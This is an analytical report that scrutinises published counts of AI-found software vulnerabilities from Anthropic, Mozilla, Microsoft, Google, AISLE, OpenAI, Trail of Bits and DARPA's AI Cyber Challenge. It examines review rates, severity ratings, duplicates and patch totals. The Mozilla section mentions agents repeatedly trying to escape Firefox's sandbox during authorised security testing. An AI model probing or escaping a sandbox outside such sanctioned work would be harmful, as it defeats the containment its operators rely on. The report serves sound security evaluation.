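Results that look independent can also involve the same person. Joshua Rogers, whose reports led to the nearly 170 fixes in late 2025, also reported AISLE's six flaws in the June 2026 release, as one of AISLE's researchers. AISLE attributes the June discoveries to its autonomous system, and Rogers may have done little more than check and submit them. But he already knew well where curl's bugs tend to be and what its maintainers accept, and AISLE doesn't say in its account whether he used that knowledge to guide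 the search.

Fort (2026), in *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days*, counts eight FreeBSD security advisories in April 2026, three credited to Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic using Claude and three to Rogers using AISLE's system. Fort calls this a match, but three advisories each are too few to establish that the two systems are equal. The count also leaves out budgets and findings not yet published, a limit Fort acknowledges in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*.

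Official credits don't show what the people and the agent each did, either. For one flaw found with Anthropic's model, curl lists two finders, "Luna with Claude" and "Anthropic". Fort is the credited reporter for AISLE's six August findings. Neither form of credit records which model ran, what scaffold it used or how many false leads a person threw away.

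## How have Anthropic's vulnerability counts held up?

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, Carlini and colleagues described a few flaws in detail and wrote that they had found thousands more of high or critical severity. Anthropic has since published figures that track that claim over seven months. These figures are good evidence that thousands of the bugs are real, weaker evidence that thousands are serious, and almost no evidence about the candidates nobody has reviewed.

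In April, the claim rested on 198 reports that hired experts had reviewed by hand. The experts gave the same severity rating as the model for 89% of the reports, and were within one level of it for 98%. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that if experts agreed with the model as often on the remaining findings, there would be over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity. They acknowledged that they couldn't be certain of this.

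The 198 bugs weren't a random sample, because Anthropic was sending the most severe-looking ones to the experts. This is a bigger problem than the sample's size, which attracted some scorn. If the sample had been random, the true rate of agreement would probably lie between 84% and 93%, which is precise enough. The 89% is also a rate of agreement about severity, not a false alarm rate. Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on security, and David Lie made this point in their essay on Schneier on Security, where they called the 89% "impressive, but incomplete" and asked for independent audits and mandatory publication of overall performance figures.

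### The counts from May to November

Anthropic published the first detailed figures on 22 May in *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) and opened its public dashboard the same day. Project Glasswing is the programme that gave selected organisations early access to the model. The table takes its May counts from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), its August counts from EconoTimes and Garrity, and its November counts from the dashboard. The fifth row is the first row minus the second.

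| | 22 May | 26 August | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 5,008 | 6,376 |
| Judged valid | 1,726 | 4,576 | 6,009 |
| True positive rate | 90.8% | 91.4% | 94.2% |
| Not reviewed | 21,119 | 21,145 | 31,590 |
| Patches Anthropic knew of | 97 | 421 | 629 |

The November figures seem to be the latest. On 30 November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gave the same totals for reports and patches.

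Over the summer, the models added 3,134 candidates to the headline total and the firms reviewed 3,108. In the autumn, the models added 11,813 and the firms reviewed only 1,368, so the reviewed share fell from 19% to 17%. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to check findings.

The May update also states that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Much of that total comes from the partners' own software, which the dashboard doesn't cover, so the total can't be checked against the counts here.

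### What counts as "valid"

The true positive rate is the share of reviewed findings that the outside firms judged to be real bugs. It includes duplicates, already known bugs and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic's examples of bugs unlikely to be fixed are those outside a project's security promises and those in code that isn't normally reachable, so a finding counted as "valid" isn't always a vulnerability.

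Anthropic says it has to use the firms' verdicts because maintainers can give theirs only after they receive and assess a report. It also warns that verdicts can be wrong in either direction. Reviewing findings this way is a sensible check on whether the model reports problems that don't exist, and among the reviewed findings it rarely did. The firms are independent of the model but not of Anthropic, which pays them. Nothing in the figures suggests that they were lenient, but a maintainer's acceptance is stronger evidence.

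New reviews alone can't explain the rise from 91.4% to 94.2%. Between August and November, the number of reviewed findings went up by 1,368, but the number judged valid went up by 1,433, and the number judged invalid fell from 432 to 367. Even if the firms had confirmed every newly reviewed finding, the rate would have reached only 93.2%.

So Anthropic or the firms must have changed some older entries, either by reclassifying invalid findings as valid or by dropping them from the count. There could be an innocent reason, such as a firm reproducing a bug on its second attempt. Anthropic's explanatory page lists changes between updates, but the list covers three other totals that fell and not this one. Until there is an explanation, the higher rate isn't good evidence that the model's reports became more accurate.

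Garrity of VulnCheck had doubted the rate since September, because Anthropic's ledger then had more withdrawn and duplicate entries (247) than fixed ones (202). This comparison is weak evidence about accuracy, because the number of fixes depends on how quickly maintainers work, and some withdrawals are harmless.

In the worst case, all 419 entries withdrawn by November were false alarms that the firms had wrongly judged valid. Counting them as invalid would lower the rate of valid findings from 94.2% to 87.7%. The error would be noticeable, but most of the reviewed findings would still be real.

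Suppose also that all 1,654 ledger entries marked as duplicates were among the 6,009. That would leave 3,936 different bugs, unless many duplicates remain unmarked. Even under these unfavourable assumptions, Anthropic's models would have found thousands of real bugs.

### The candidates nobody has reviewed

The 94.2% rate may not hold for all 37,966 candidates. The reviewed findings are not a random sample, because Anthropic gives priority to findings that look serious. If they were, multiplying the two numbers would give a very good estimate of about 35,800 real findings, with a margin of error in the rate of less than one percentage point. Echo, a software supply chain company whose analysis Help Net Security reported, made the same objection to the May figures, saying that the rate may describe only the best candidates.

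The total number of valid candidates depends on how many of the 31,590 unreviewed ones are valid, and a more precise estimate from the reviewed sample can't settle that. The published counts are compatible with a total of about 21,800, if half of the unreviewed candidates are valid, and with about 12,300, if a fifth are.

It isn't clear that the unreviewed candidates are much less likely to be real bugs. Anthropic prioritizes candidates by severity rather than certainty, and a minor bug can be as real as a serious one. Of the 45 reports its scanner sent to curl in November, 41 described real problems, although Anthropic rated nearly all 45 low severity. But curl is only one project, and some of the unreviewed candidates may be little more than guesses.

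Reviewing a random sample of 400 unreviewed candidates would settle most of this, because it would give the true positive rate among all the unreviewed candidates to within about five percentage points. This would take fairly little work, since the firms have already done sixteen times as many reviews.

Anthropic's own extrapolation in May was more careful than multiplying the whole pile. The model had rated 6,202 of the 23,019 candidates as high or critical. The firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of these, found 1,587 (90.6%) to be real, and confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. Applying the second rate to all 6,202 gives:

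$$6{,}202 \times \frac{1{,}094}{1{,}752} \approx 3{,}870$$

This is the "nearly 3,900" in Anthropic's May update. It applies the rate only to findings that the model had put in the same severity range, and it deducts those that the reviewers downgraded. It still assumes that the 4,450 unchecked findings resemble the checked ones and that few of them are duplicates. It also leaves out serious bugs that the model underrated, which would raise the count. Some certainly exist, since the firms in Anthropic's November comparison raised 38 of 438 findings from medium or low to high or critical.

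Shostack + Friends Blog understated the May results, the opposite of the mistake that inflates the total. It divided the projected 3,900 serious bugs by all 23,019 candidates, of any severity, and called the result, about 17%, a "true positive rate." (The share reviewed by November is also about 17%, but this is a coincidence.) That calculation counts every real bug of medium or low severity as a failure. The 17% is better understood as an estimate of the share of candidates that are both real and serious, which is useful to anyone who has to sort through them.

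### How serious were the findings?

The April claim was about high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities, so it depends as much on the severity ratings as on whether the bugs are real. Four comparisons of the model's ratings with other people's gave considerably different results. The first two use the outside firms' ratings. The third, Echo's analysis of the 27 advisories that had CVE records by May, uses independent scores and the maintainers' ratings. For the fourth, Garrity used the August ledger and included only findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated.

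| Compared with Claude | Findings | Claude: high or critical | Other assessor: high or critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside firms, May | 1,752 | 100% | 62% (69% of the real ones) |
| Outside firms, November | 1,868 | 77% | 76% |
| Maintainers and independent scores (Echo) | 27 | 85% | 63% |
| Maintainers (Garrity) | Not stated | 91.5% | 51.3% |

The November comparison seems to leave out most of the cases in which Claude and the firms disagreed, so it is probably weaker evidence against the critics than it looks. Among the findings it includes, Claude and the firms gave the same rating to 88.0% and were within one level on 97.9%, almost the same as in April.

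By May, reviewers had lowered 493 real findings from high or critical to medium or low. The November table has only 57 such cases, even though it is more recent. It covers only reviewed findings in the ledger, which lists those that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. There are 1,868 of these, less than a third of the 6,009 that the firms had judged valid. Since Anthropic reports the most serious findings first, a finding that a firm downgrades is probably left for later and doesn't appear in the table. A change in which of Claude's ratings Anthropic uses could also explain part of the difference. The 88.0% therefore describes only the findings selected for reporting, and the May figures are a better guide to how the model's ratings hold up on review.

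Even in the November table, the firms agreed with only 170 of Claude's 302 critical ratings, or 56%. They lowered 110 to high. Including findings that the firms raised to critical, the table has 189 critical vulnerabilities, far fewer than the "over a thousand" that Carlini and colleagues projected in April. However, their projection also covered closed-source software, and the table leaves out thousands of reviewed findings.

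Maintainers were even stricter. In Echo's set, they agreed with only one of the model's eight critical ratings. By their standard, 14 of the model's 27 ratings were wrong. Thirteen were too high, and one, for a flaw in the data file processing tool jq, was too low.

In two of Echo's cases, the model rated flaws as more severe than the maintainers did. It rated a flaw in Temporal, a workflow system, as critical because an attacker could interfere with other users' workflows. Temporal's maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10, because the attacker would already need control of an area holding a privileged internal credential and could affect only workflows they knew about. The model also rated a flaw in MinIO, a storage system, as critical. An outside firm rated it high, and MinIO settled on medium because an attack required administrator-level access and allowed only reading.

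In both cases the model seems to have described the damage correctly but given too little weight to what the attacker needs beforehand. Anthropic similarly explains that projects often have their own severity rules, which Claude can't see when it rates a finding, and that the outside firms take this context into account.

Garrity's gap of 91.5% to 51.3% is the widest of the four, but he doesn't state how many findings it covers. Maintainers' ratings usually come from a published advisory, so the set is limited to findings with an advisory, which could differ from the rest in either direction. Still, Anthropic can't easily dismiss the maintainers' ratings, because under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, it generally defers to maintainers when the two disagree about severity.

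The projection of thousands of serious vulnerabilities could be right even by the maintainers' severity standards. According to Garrity's figures, maintainers kept at most 56% of Claude's high and critical ratings (51.3 divided by 91.5). Of the 6,202 findings that Claude had rated high or critical by May, about 5,600 would be real at the rate found on review. If maintainers kept 56% of those ratings, about 3,150 serious vulnerabilities would remain. This is only a rough check, because it combines rates from unrepresentative samples. The projection of over a thousand critical vulnerabilities looks much less secure.

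### Why so few patches?

By late May, maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 findings Anthropic had reported. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called this "weird" and thought there was "something fishy about the data". He objected that Anthropic released no details and was in effect asking the public to trust it.

Schneier also wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos found vulnerabilities better than other models. A reader, Chris Drake, replied that nobody could be sure of that without the data that Schneier complained was missing. Drake was right, because missing data is a reason to withhold judgement on the comparison.

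Anthropic had given three reasons for the low number of patches. First, maintainers were still early in the 90-day period before publication. Second, some were fixing bugs without an advisory, so Anthropic had to search for those patches itself, using Claude, and probably missed some. Third, maintainers already had more security work than they could handle, and several had asked Anthropic to slow down.

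The first reason can explain only part of the shortfall. By 26 August, the 90 days had passed for every report sent by 22 May. Anthropic then knew of 421 patches in all, some of them presumably for later reports. So at most 26% of the 1,596 findings reported by May had a known patch after the full period. (The real share could be somewhat higher if the 1,596 included duplicates.)

The second reason is harder to check. Of the 97 patches known in May, 88 had an advisory or CVE record and nine did not. Silent fixes may be rare, or Anthropic's search may rarely find them.

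The third reason fits what maintainers have said, including Stenberg's account of curl. For comparison, Anthropic says business customers used a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in their code in three weeks. This also fits the third reason, because those customers didn't have to wait for a volunteer to read a stranger's report. But Anthropic gives no independent check of those 2,100.

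The May update also states that a high- or critical-severity bug takes two weeks to patch on average. By then, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 such bugs Anthropic had reported. If the average includes only finished patches, it leaves out the 455 unpatched bugs, and the true average must be longer. Fuzzing experiments have the same problem with runs that time out.

By November, known patches had risen to 629, or 12% of the 5,087 reported findings. The criticism that almost nothing had been patched is out of date, but most of the reported bugs were still open as far as Anthropic knew. On its dashboard, Anthropic describes the true positive rate as only one indication of impact and the number of patches as a more reliable one, though it rises slowly.

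This is good advice, but maintainers also patch ordinary bugs. Curl's maintainers, for example, soon dealt with most of the ordinary bugs that Anthropic's scanner had reported as vulnerabilities. A patch is strong evidence that a finding was real and worth fixing, but only an advisory or the maintainers' word shows that they considered it a security problem.

### Totals that don't match

VulnCheck has analyzed Anthropic's figures more persistently than any other outside group. It sells data on vulnerabilities and on which ones attackers use, so it stands to gain from showing that a public record is unreliable. Garrity's posts about the ledger end with an invitation to see the company's products. But VulnCheck's arithmetic can be checked, and much of it is right.

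In September, Garrity pointed out that Anthropic's dashboard reported 421 patched findings, while its ledger marked 202 as fixed. The separate list of CVE records had 70 entries, but the main ledger contained 82. For GitHub advisories, the corresponding numbers were 49 and 77. He suspected that Anthropic had used AI to compile the ledger and hadn't reviewed it properly, though he had no direct evidence.

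The main mismatch has since grown. In November, the dashboard reported 629 patches, while the ledger marked 217 findings as fixed. This may be because findings aren't marked as fixed until Anthropic reveals them. Under its policy at the time, the company generally waited 45 days after a patch before publishing full details. But 68 days passed between the August and November updates, so the wait should have been over for all 421 patches known in August, and at least 204 of those weren't marked as fixed in November. The policy allows longer waits, and the ledger may be updated slowly. Anthropic's glossary doesn't define "fixed", so outsiders can't tell what explains the gap.

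Critics have sometimes treated the smaller number as the total. VulnCheck wrote in November that Anthropic had "fixed just 15 more" findings since September, because the ledger's count had gone from 202 to 217. Over the same period, the dashboard's count of patches rose by 208. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, repeated the figure of 217 and reported that Anthropic had not responded to a request for comment. VulnCheck itself had traced 442 CVE records to Anthropic by then, which suggests that 217 is too low.

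The 442 isn't directly comparable with the 230 CVE records on the dashboard, because VulnCheck also searches credits in advisories and changes to the Linux kernel. Attribution can be difficult. When VulnCheck first searched the public records in April, 75 mentioned Anthropic, 40 credited its researchers, and only one named Glasswing.

VulnCheck also reports that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 vulnerabilities, and treats this as evidence against Anthropic's warnings about the danger. This is weak evidence. The number may be low because the flaws were of little use to attackers, but it would also be low if defenders had succeeded in fixing dangerous flaws before attackers used them, or if nobody had noticed the attacks.

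Anthropic has addressed some of VulnCheck's complaints. In June, Garrity noticed that the ledger omitted the FreeBSD flaw, the only vulnerability for which Anthropic's April article had given a CVE number. The ledger also gave CVE numbers for only 14 of the 27 fixed findings. The November dashboard includes the FreeBSD flaw and links each listed CVE record to a finding. As described earlier, Anthropic also marked its duplicates and stopped counting them.

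Garrity asked Anthropic to publish the individual scores behind each severity rating, such as the score for how much access an attacker needs. Readers could then see whether the model overrates the damage or underrates the obstacles to an attack, as it did in the Temporal and MinIO cases. The November glossary still defines severity only as each assessor's rating on a four-level scale.

### Deadlines and human review

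Under Anthropic's policy, details would generally become public after 90 days. In June, Garrity counted ten findings past the deadline and 168 more due to reach it within a month, and asked whether Anthropic would follow the policy.

On 16 November, Anthropic acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities had passed the deadline without being published. It gave the maintainers another 30 days, after which it would publish the reports on the dashboard. It did not say in the announcement how many vulnerabilities were overdue. The delay left the public without the evidence that was supposed to back up the counts, though it wasn't necessarily careless, since holding back the details of an unpatched flaw can protect users.

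The other promise concerned human review. In April, Carlini and colleagues described contractors "manually validating every bug report before we send it out". They expected that Anthropic might eventually have to relax this, and promised to announce any change in advance. By the May update, Anthropic had sent maintainers 1,129 findings without this check, or 71% of all those reported. It said the maintainers had asked for them.

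A maintainer who requests unchecked reports has accepted the extra work, so sending them is a much smaller problem than flooding maintainers who didn't ask. But of the 5,087 findings reported by November, 3,225 (63%) had not been through an outside firm. The dashboard warns that these may include false positives, and the 94.2% rate doesn't apply to them. Anthropic's current policy nevertheless states that every report "generally" reflects a finding that a human researcher has confirmed. That is hard to reconcile with the 63% figure unless Anthropic's own staff checked many of these reports.

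Anthropic has since launched OSS Scanner, a regular service that sends unreviewed reports to open-source projects that opt in (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). Maintainers get the findings sooner, without waiting for the firms. But the shorter publication deadlines that begin in January 2027 won't apply to findings that no human has reviewed. Unless maintainers publish the reports themselves, as curl does, outsiders may have no way to find out how many were right.

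## How have other organisations' claims held up?

Anthropic publishes running totals of its findings from candidate to patch, but few other organisations do. Most announce a batch of vulnerabilities and name whoever confirmed them. This may be the company that makes the software, independent maintainers, or a competition organiser who planted the bugs, and each can vouch for different things. Readers also need to know whether the bugs are distinct and new, how many findings the organisation discarded, and which parts of the work people did rather than the AI agent.

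### Companies that checked their own software

On 12 May 2026, Microsoft announced that MDASH had helped its researchers find 16 vulnerabilities in Windows, 10 of them in the component that handles network traffic. Microsoft rated four of them "critical" and the other 12 "important". Five could let an attacker run code on the machine, and six could only disrupt a service.

There is little reason to doubt that these bugs are real. A Windows patch goes to an enormous number of machines and can break things, so Microsoft is unlikely to ship one for an imaginary flaw. But Microsoft built MDASH, was preparing to offer it to customers and set the severity ratings itself, so the ratings are less reliable than the claim that the bugs exist.

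The announcement's dates aren't entirely consistent. It says all 16 vulnerabilities were part of that day's monthly security release, but its detailed descriptions of two of them say Microsoft patched both in April. Those two are among the four critical ones, so the May release apparently contained at most 14 new fixes, two of them critical. MDASH may still have found all 16, but the batch seems to cover more than a month's work.

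Microsoft doesn't say how many candidates were rejected in addition to the 16. It is more careful than many about credit, writing that the system "helped researchers" and naming two teams of specialists in attacking Windows who took part, but it doesn't explain how they and the agents divided the work. For each of the two flaws, it also includes a section on why "single-model systems missed this bug", but it reports no test of such a system on the same code, so its explanation remains a hypothesis. The explanation is plausible because one flaw involves six source files, and the best clue is a correct version of the same code elsewhere.

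Mozilla announced in April that it had fixed 271 bugs found by Mythos Preview in Firefox 150. Mozilla doesn't sell the model, so it has less to gain from a large number than Microsoft or Anthropic. However, other public figures for the same release were very different. The Next Web pointed out in *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* that the official advisory lists only 41 CVE records. Mozilla then explained its counting method in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*.

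| What the figure counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Bugs found by Mythos Preview and fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Bugs covered by three grouped CVE records for Firefox 150 | 316 |
| CVE records in the Firefox 150 advisory | 41 |
| Security bugs fixed in all Firefox releases in April | 423 |

Mozilla groups the bugs its own staff find, so three records cover 316 of them. Besides the 271, these include 45 that Mozilla found by other means, such as fuzzing, manual inspection or other models. Of the 423 bugs fixed in April, outsiders reported 41. Mozilla's own work found another 111, which it attributes in roughly equal parts to Mythos Preview, other models and older techniques. Adding the two-thirds of these found with AI models to the 271 gives Mozilla's AI system about 345 of the 423, or four in five. Throughout 2025, Mozilla typically fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month.

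Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. It rates a bug as high when a sanitizer reports certain kinds of memory error, on the assumption that an attacker could exploit any such error with enough effort. Its engineers generally don't try to prove this. The policy makes sense for a maintainer, because engineers could fix several errors in the time it takes to show that one is harmless. But a high rating doesn't show that an attacker could take over the browser with that bug alone. Mozilla explains that an attacker usually needs to combine several flaws, because Firefox runs web pages inside a sandbox, a restricted process with little access to the rest of the computer.

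The low-rated bugs include harmless crashes, which curl's maintainers would probably call ordinary bugs. Mozilla also published 12 of its bug reports for outsiders to examine, and one describes a weakness that would matter only in combination with a second, hypothetical flaw. Mozilla had good reason to fix it, but a stricter project might not have called it a vulnerability.

The change from earlier in the year is also hard to interpret. In February, the 112 reports from Opus 4.6 had led to 22 CVE records. *Mythos Mystery in Mozilla Numbers*, a critical blog post by flyingpenguin, asks whether Mozilla changed what it was counting between that figure and the 271 for Mythos Preview. The question is fair, because the 22 are CVE records and the 271 are bugs, so the figures don't show that Mythos Preview did twelve times as well as Opus 4.6.

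The post's own calculation errs in the other direction. It divides the 271 by the three grouped records, as if the 271 were submissions, and gets a ratio of 90 to 1, against 5 to 1 in February. But the 271 were bugs that Mozilla had fixed, and there were so few records because of Mozilla's grouping policy. The 112 is more comparable to the 271. Even that comparison doesn't isolate the model's effect, because by April Mozilla had built its own scaffold and was running many searches in parallel.

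Mozilla doesn't report how many candidates its system or its engineers rejected. It says that early trials with older models raised too many false alarms to be practical, and that the newer system works because it builds and runs a test case for each suspected bug. People chose which files to search, partly by judgement, and more than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

Mozilla also describes some failed searches. Its engineers read the agents' logs and saw many attempts to escape the sandbox by a route that Mozilla had closed with an earlier design change. Failures like these are useful evidence that a defence works, at least against that model, but announcements rarely mention them.

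Google reported even larger figures for its Chrome browser. It fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined, and SecurityWeek reports that Google credits an agent system built on its Gemini model. However, the total covers all security fixes in the two versions, including any for bugs that outsiders reported. Security Affairs, in *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs*, reports that by March, Chrome had received more outside bug reports than in all of 2025. Google responded by changing its reward programme to favour findings that its own tools miss. Outside researchers therefore presumably found some of the 1,072 bugs, and many of those researchers probably used AI themselves.

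### Maintainers with no stake in the tool

AISLE's best-known claim concerns OpenSSL, the encryption library. *What AI Security Research Looks Like When It Works* (Fort) states that AISLE's system originally discovered all 12 vulnerabilities announced with OpenSSL's release of 27 January 2026. The maintainers' notice, *OpenSSL Security Advisory* (Mraz, 2026), supports this by naming AISLE staff as reporters of all 12. The maintainers rated one vulnerability as high severity, one as moderate and ten as low.

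Another researcher independently reported the moderate flaw on 14 October 2025, about a month after AISLE's first report, dated 11 September. All 12 flaws appear to have been new to the maintainers, which is what Fort means by "zero-day".

OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview*, which introduced the company's own bug-finding agent, also lists the OpenSSL flaws rated high and moderate among the agent's discoveries, although OpenSSL's notice doesn't mention OpenAI. The announcement refers to 14 CVE records "with dual reporting on two" but lists 16, so the two OpenSSL flaws are probably the ones with dual reporting. If OpenAI's agent found them independently, both companies' claims are true, but adding their totals would count the two most serious flaws twice.

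OpenSSL counts the 12 vulnerabilities as distinct, since each has its own record. Three come from the same kind of mistake in different functions, using a value without checking its type, so the agent may have found one and then the other two by looking for variants of it.

The high-severity flaw was real, but the first notice understated its scope, even though the maintainers had studied it. In February, Jan Lübbe of the engineering firm Pengutronix reported that the flaw also affected a second type of encrypted message, and OpenSSL updated the notice.

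AISLE's "twelve out of twelve" is its share of the flaws fixed in one OpenSSL release. If AISLE had found only two flaws and nobody else had reported any, it could have claimed two out of two. The figure shows that AISLE found more flaws than anyone else whose reports went into that release, but it doesn't measure how many flaws remain in OpenSSL.

Fort also writes that maintainers accepted all of the more than 100 other vulnerabilities for which AISLE received CVE records. Schloegel and colleagues audited fuzzing papers' CVE records and found that many of the papers had worse outcomes. But a list of CVE records omits most of the reports that maintainers reject, so it can't be used as a true positive rate.

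Fort suggests asking whether humans are "still doing the hard parts" in any such system. AISLE states in its press release that AI discovered all 12 OpenSSL flaws and that its research team validated them. That statement leaves open how many findings the team discarded and how long the work took. AISLE staff wrote or helped to write the fixes for five of the 12 flaws, and Fort says that the AI system proposed all five fixes.

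A pilot by GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, gives a rough idea of how many AI findings people discard. In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, Wolf and Cochran (2026) say the pilot turned "thousands of raw AI findings" into 99 private reports for six open-source projects. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, fewer than one finding in 20 became a report.

*開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, describes a pilot in which a Microsoft model scanned the code, GitHub's security team removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers checked the remaining findings by hand and worked out fixes. The manual checks took about two days per project. Many of the discarded findings may have been repeats of real bugs, so the pilot doesn't provide a false alarm rate for the model.

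By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported bugs and included 14 of the fixes in official releases. So they agreed that the code needed changing in at least 56% of cases. The count doesn't separate reports they rejected from reports they hadn't yet dealt with. A maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-processing program, said that it takes half an hour to an hour to read and understand an ordinary security report before starting a repair, and that reports with checked suggestions made the work much more efficient.

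OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme works in a similar way. The security firm Trail of Bits runs OpenAI's models on open-source projects in consultation with the maintainers, and its engineers review every security finding before a maintainer sees it. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) acknowledges that this review is needed because frontier models "also produce a high volume of false positives". Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) adds that without guidance, models tend to rate everything as critical. The engineers got much better results when a project had written down what it does and doesn't promise. For example, one Python encryption library's security documentation greatly reduced the number of false positives. Files that point models to the documentation they should consult gave the best and most consistent results.

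The first week covered 19 projects and produced 64 proposed code changes, of which maintainers had merged 37. Some of these added tests or features unrelated to vulnerabilities, so they shouldn't count as security findings. The maintainers of aiohttp, a networking library, fixed all eight of the issues they received within hours, which is strong evidence that those issues were real.

Trail of Bits also keeps a public tally, which has reached 2,036 "potential bugs" in 70 codebases. Maintainers have merged fixes for 466 of them, and fixes for another 213 are waiting. The other 1,357 are labelled "reported + confirmed", which combines two very different stages. The total also includes an undisclosed number of reports closed during triage, so readers can't calculate a true positive rate.

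The tally probably contains some duplicates too. Two entries for Scapy, a tool for creating and reading network traffic, have titles that are identical except for one word at the end. Several other pairs are nearly as close. Similar titles don't prove that the bugs are the same, but a careful count would need to check. (Trail of Bits calls deduplication the easiest of the maintainers' problems to solve technically.)

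The table compares the share of reports with known fixes in these two programmes and in Anthropic's search of open-source software.

| Programme | Reports | Known fixes | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub and Microsoft pilot | 99 | 55 | 56% |
| Patch the Planet | 2,036 | 466 | 23% |
| Anthropic's open-source search | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

The programmes differ too much for this to be a ranking of their models' accuracy. The pilot supplied a checked explanation and a suggested fix with each report, and Trail of Bits' engineers often write the patches themselves. Most of Anthropic's reports went to maintainers without an outside firm's review. The programmes also chose different projects and have been running for different lengths of time. The order is roughly what one would expect if maintainers' time is the main limit, but a comparison of three such different programmes can't establish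 that.

### Totals announced before outside confirmation

OpenAI's largest counts of findings come from customers' code. In 30 days, Codex Security scanned more than 1.2 million commits (sets of code changes) and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings. These are the tool's own findings, so they are closer to Anthropic's candidates than to confirmed vulnerabilities, although the tool tests some of them automatically.

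OpenAI presents the low rate of critical findings, under 0.1% of commits, as a sign that the tool produces little noise. But the rate only shows that the tool raises few alarms, and it would be the same if all 792 critical findings were wrong.

According to the announcement, false positive rates fell by more than 50% during the trial, and findings with exaggerated severity fell by more than 90%. These figures are hard to use without the starting values. A false positive rate that halved could have fallen from 80% to 40% or from 10% to 5%, and those two tools would be very different for a reviewer to work with.

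In 2025, Google announced the first public batch of vulnerabilities found by Big Sleep, its AI bug finder. The 20 flaws were in widely used open-source software, such as the video program FFmpeg. iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI* reported that maintainers had been told about the flaws but had not yet fixed them. Google therefore kept the details private, so outsiders could not yet check its claim.

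According to Ammon News' *Google says its AI-based bug hunter found 20 security vulnerabilities*, Google said that the AI found and reproduced each vulnerability, and that a human expert checked the findings before Google reported them. The total of 20 therefore excludes any findings the expert rejected.

### A competition with planted bugs

The US defence research agency DARPA could answer some questions that companies can't, because its AI Cyber Challenge used planted bugs. In the final in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched real open-source programs for about 143 hours and tried to repair the bugs they found. Nobody could help the systems once the round had started, so it is unusually clear what people contributed. The teams built the systems, and the organisers chose the programs and supplied entry points for testing them.

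DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of 63 planted bugs (86%) and patched 43 (68%). DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* had given the total as 70, which made the discovery rate 77%, but the organisers later corrected the total to 63. The 86% combines the results of all seven systems, so it is an upper limit on any single system's discovery rate.

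Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, analysed the results using the organisers' data and the teams' code. Many of them work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team. To see how hard the bugs were, they ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same programs, three times for up to six hours. At least one run found 34 of the 63 bugs. The fuzzer found 30 of the 40 bugs in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs.

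The fuzzer had an advantage because the researchers ran it only at entry points that led to a planted bug, while the competing systems had to search every entry point. The competitors also had an advantage, because their 54 is a combined total for seven systems, each with $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models. The Java result is still good evidence that the systems could find bugs that ordinary fuzzing misses.

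It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to AI, because all the teams also used fuzzers. BugBuster, which relied mainly on fuzzing and gave language models only supporting tasks, had the second-highest score for finding bugs, with 70.1 points to the winner's 79.6. But two strong rivals had stopped working partway through the competition. The Java results give a fairer comparison, because the organisers released nearly all the Java bugs while most systems were still running. BugBuster came fifth on Java, and RoboDuck, which was designed around agents, came first.

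Reliability strongly affected the final ranking. Zhang, Park and colleagues estimate that a system that applied only basic techniques without breaking down would have finished in the top three. One system, Lacrosse, produced more than 1,200 inputs that triggered a single planted bug, then ran out of resources and crashed. It finished last, though a count of crashing inputs would have made it look very productive.

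The competition also deducted points for inaccurate submissions. The penalty was mild, since a team that got half its submissions wrong on a challenge lost only 6% of its score there. Still, RoboDuck's team lost 16.3 points this way and would otherwise have finished second. An organisation that announces a total of its successes faces no comparable penalty for its false alarms.

The systems also found 18 real vulnerabilities that nobody had planted, 12 in Java programs and six in C. Maintainers independently found and fixed one of these at about the same time. The 86% covers only the planted vulnerabilities, most of which were handmade imitations of past ones. There is no equivalent figure for the real vulnerabilities because nobody knows how many there were in total.

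DARPA's figure of about $152 per completed task also needs care, because a "task" could be an input that triggers a bug, a patch, a verdict on someone else's report, or a correct grouping of these. The teams spent about $359,000 altogether, or roughly $5,000 for each of the 72 planted and real vulnerabilities. That is a high estimate of the cost of discovery, because seven systems duplicated one another's work and much of the money went on patches.

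### Counts that combine many finders

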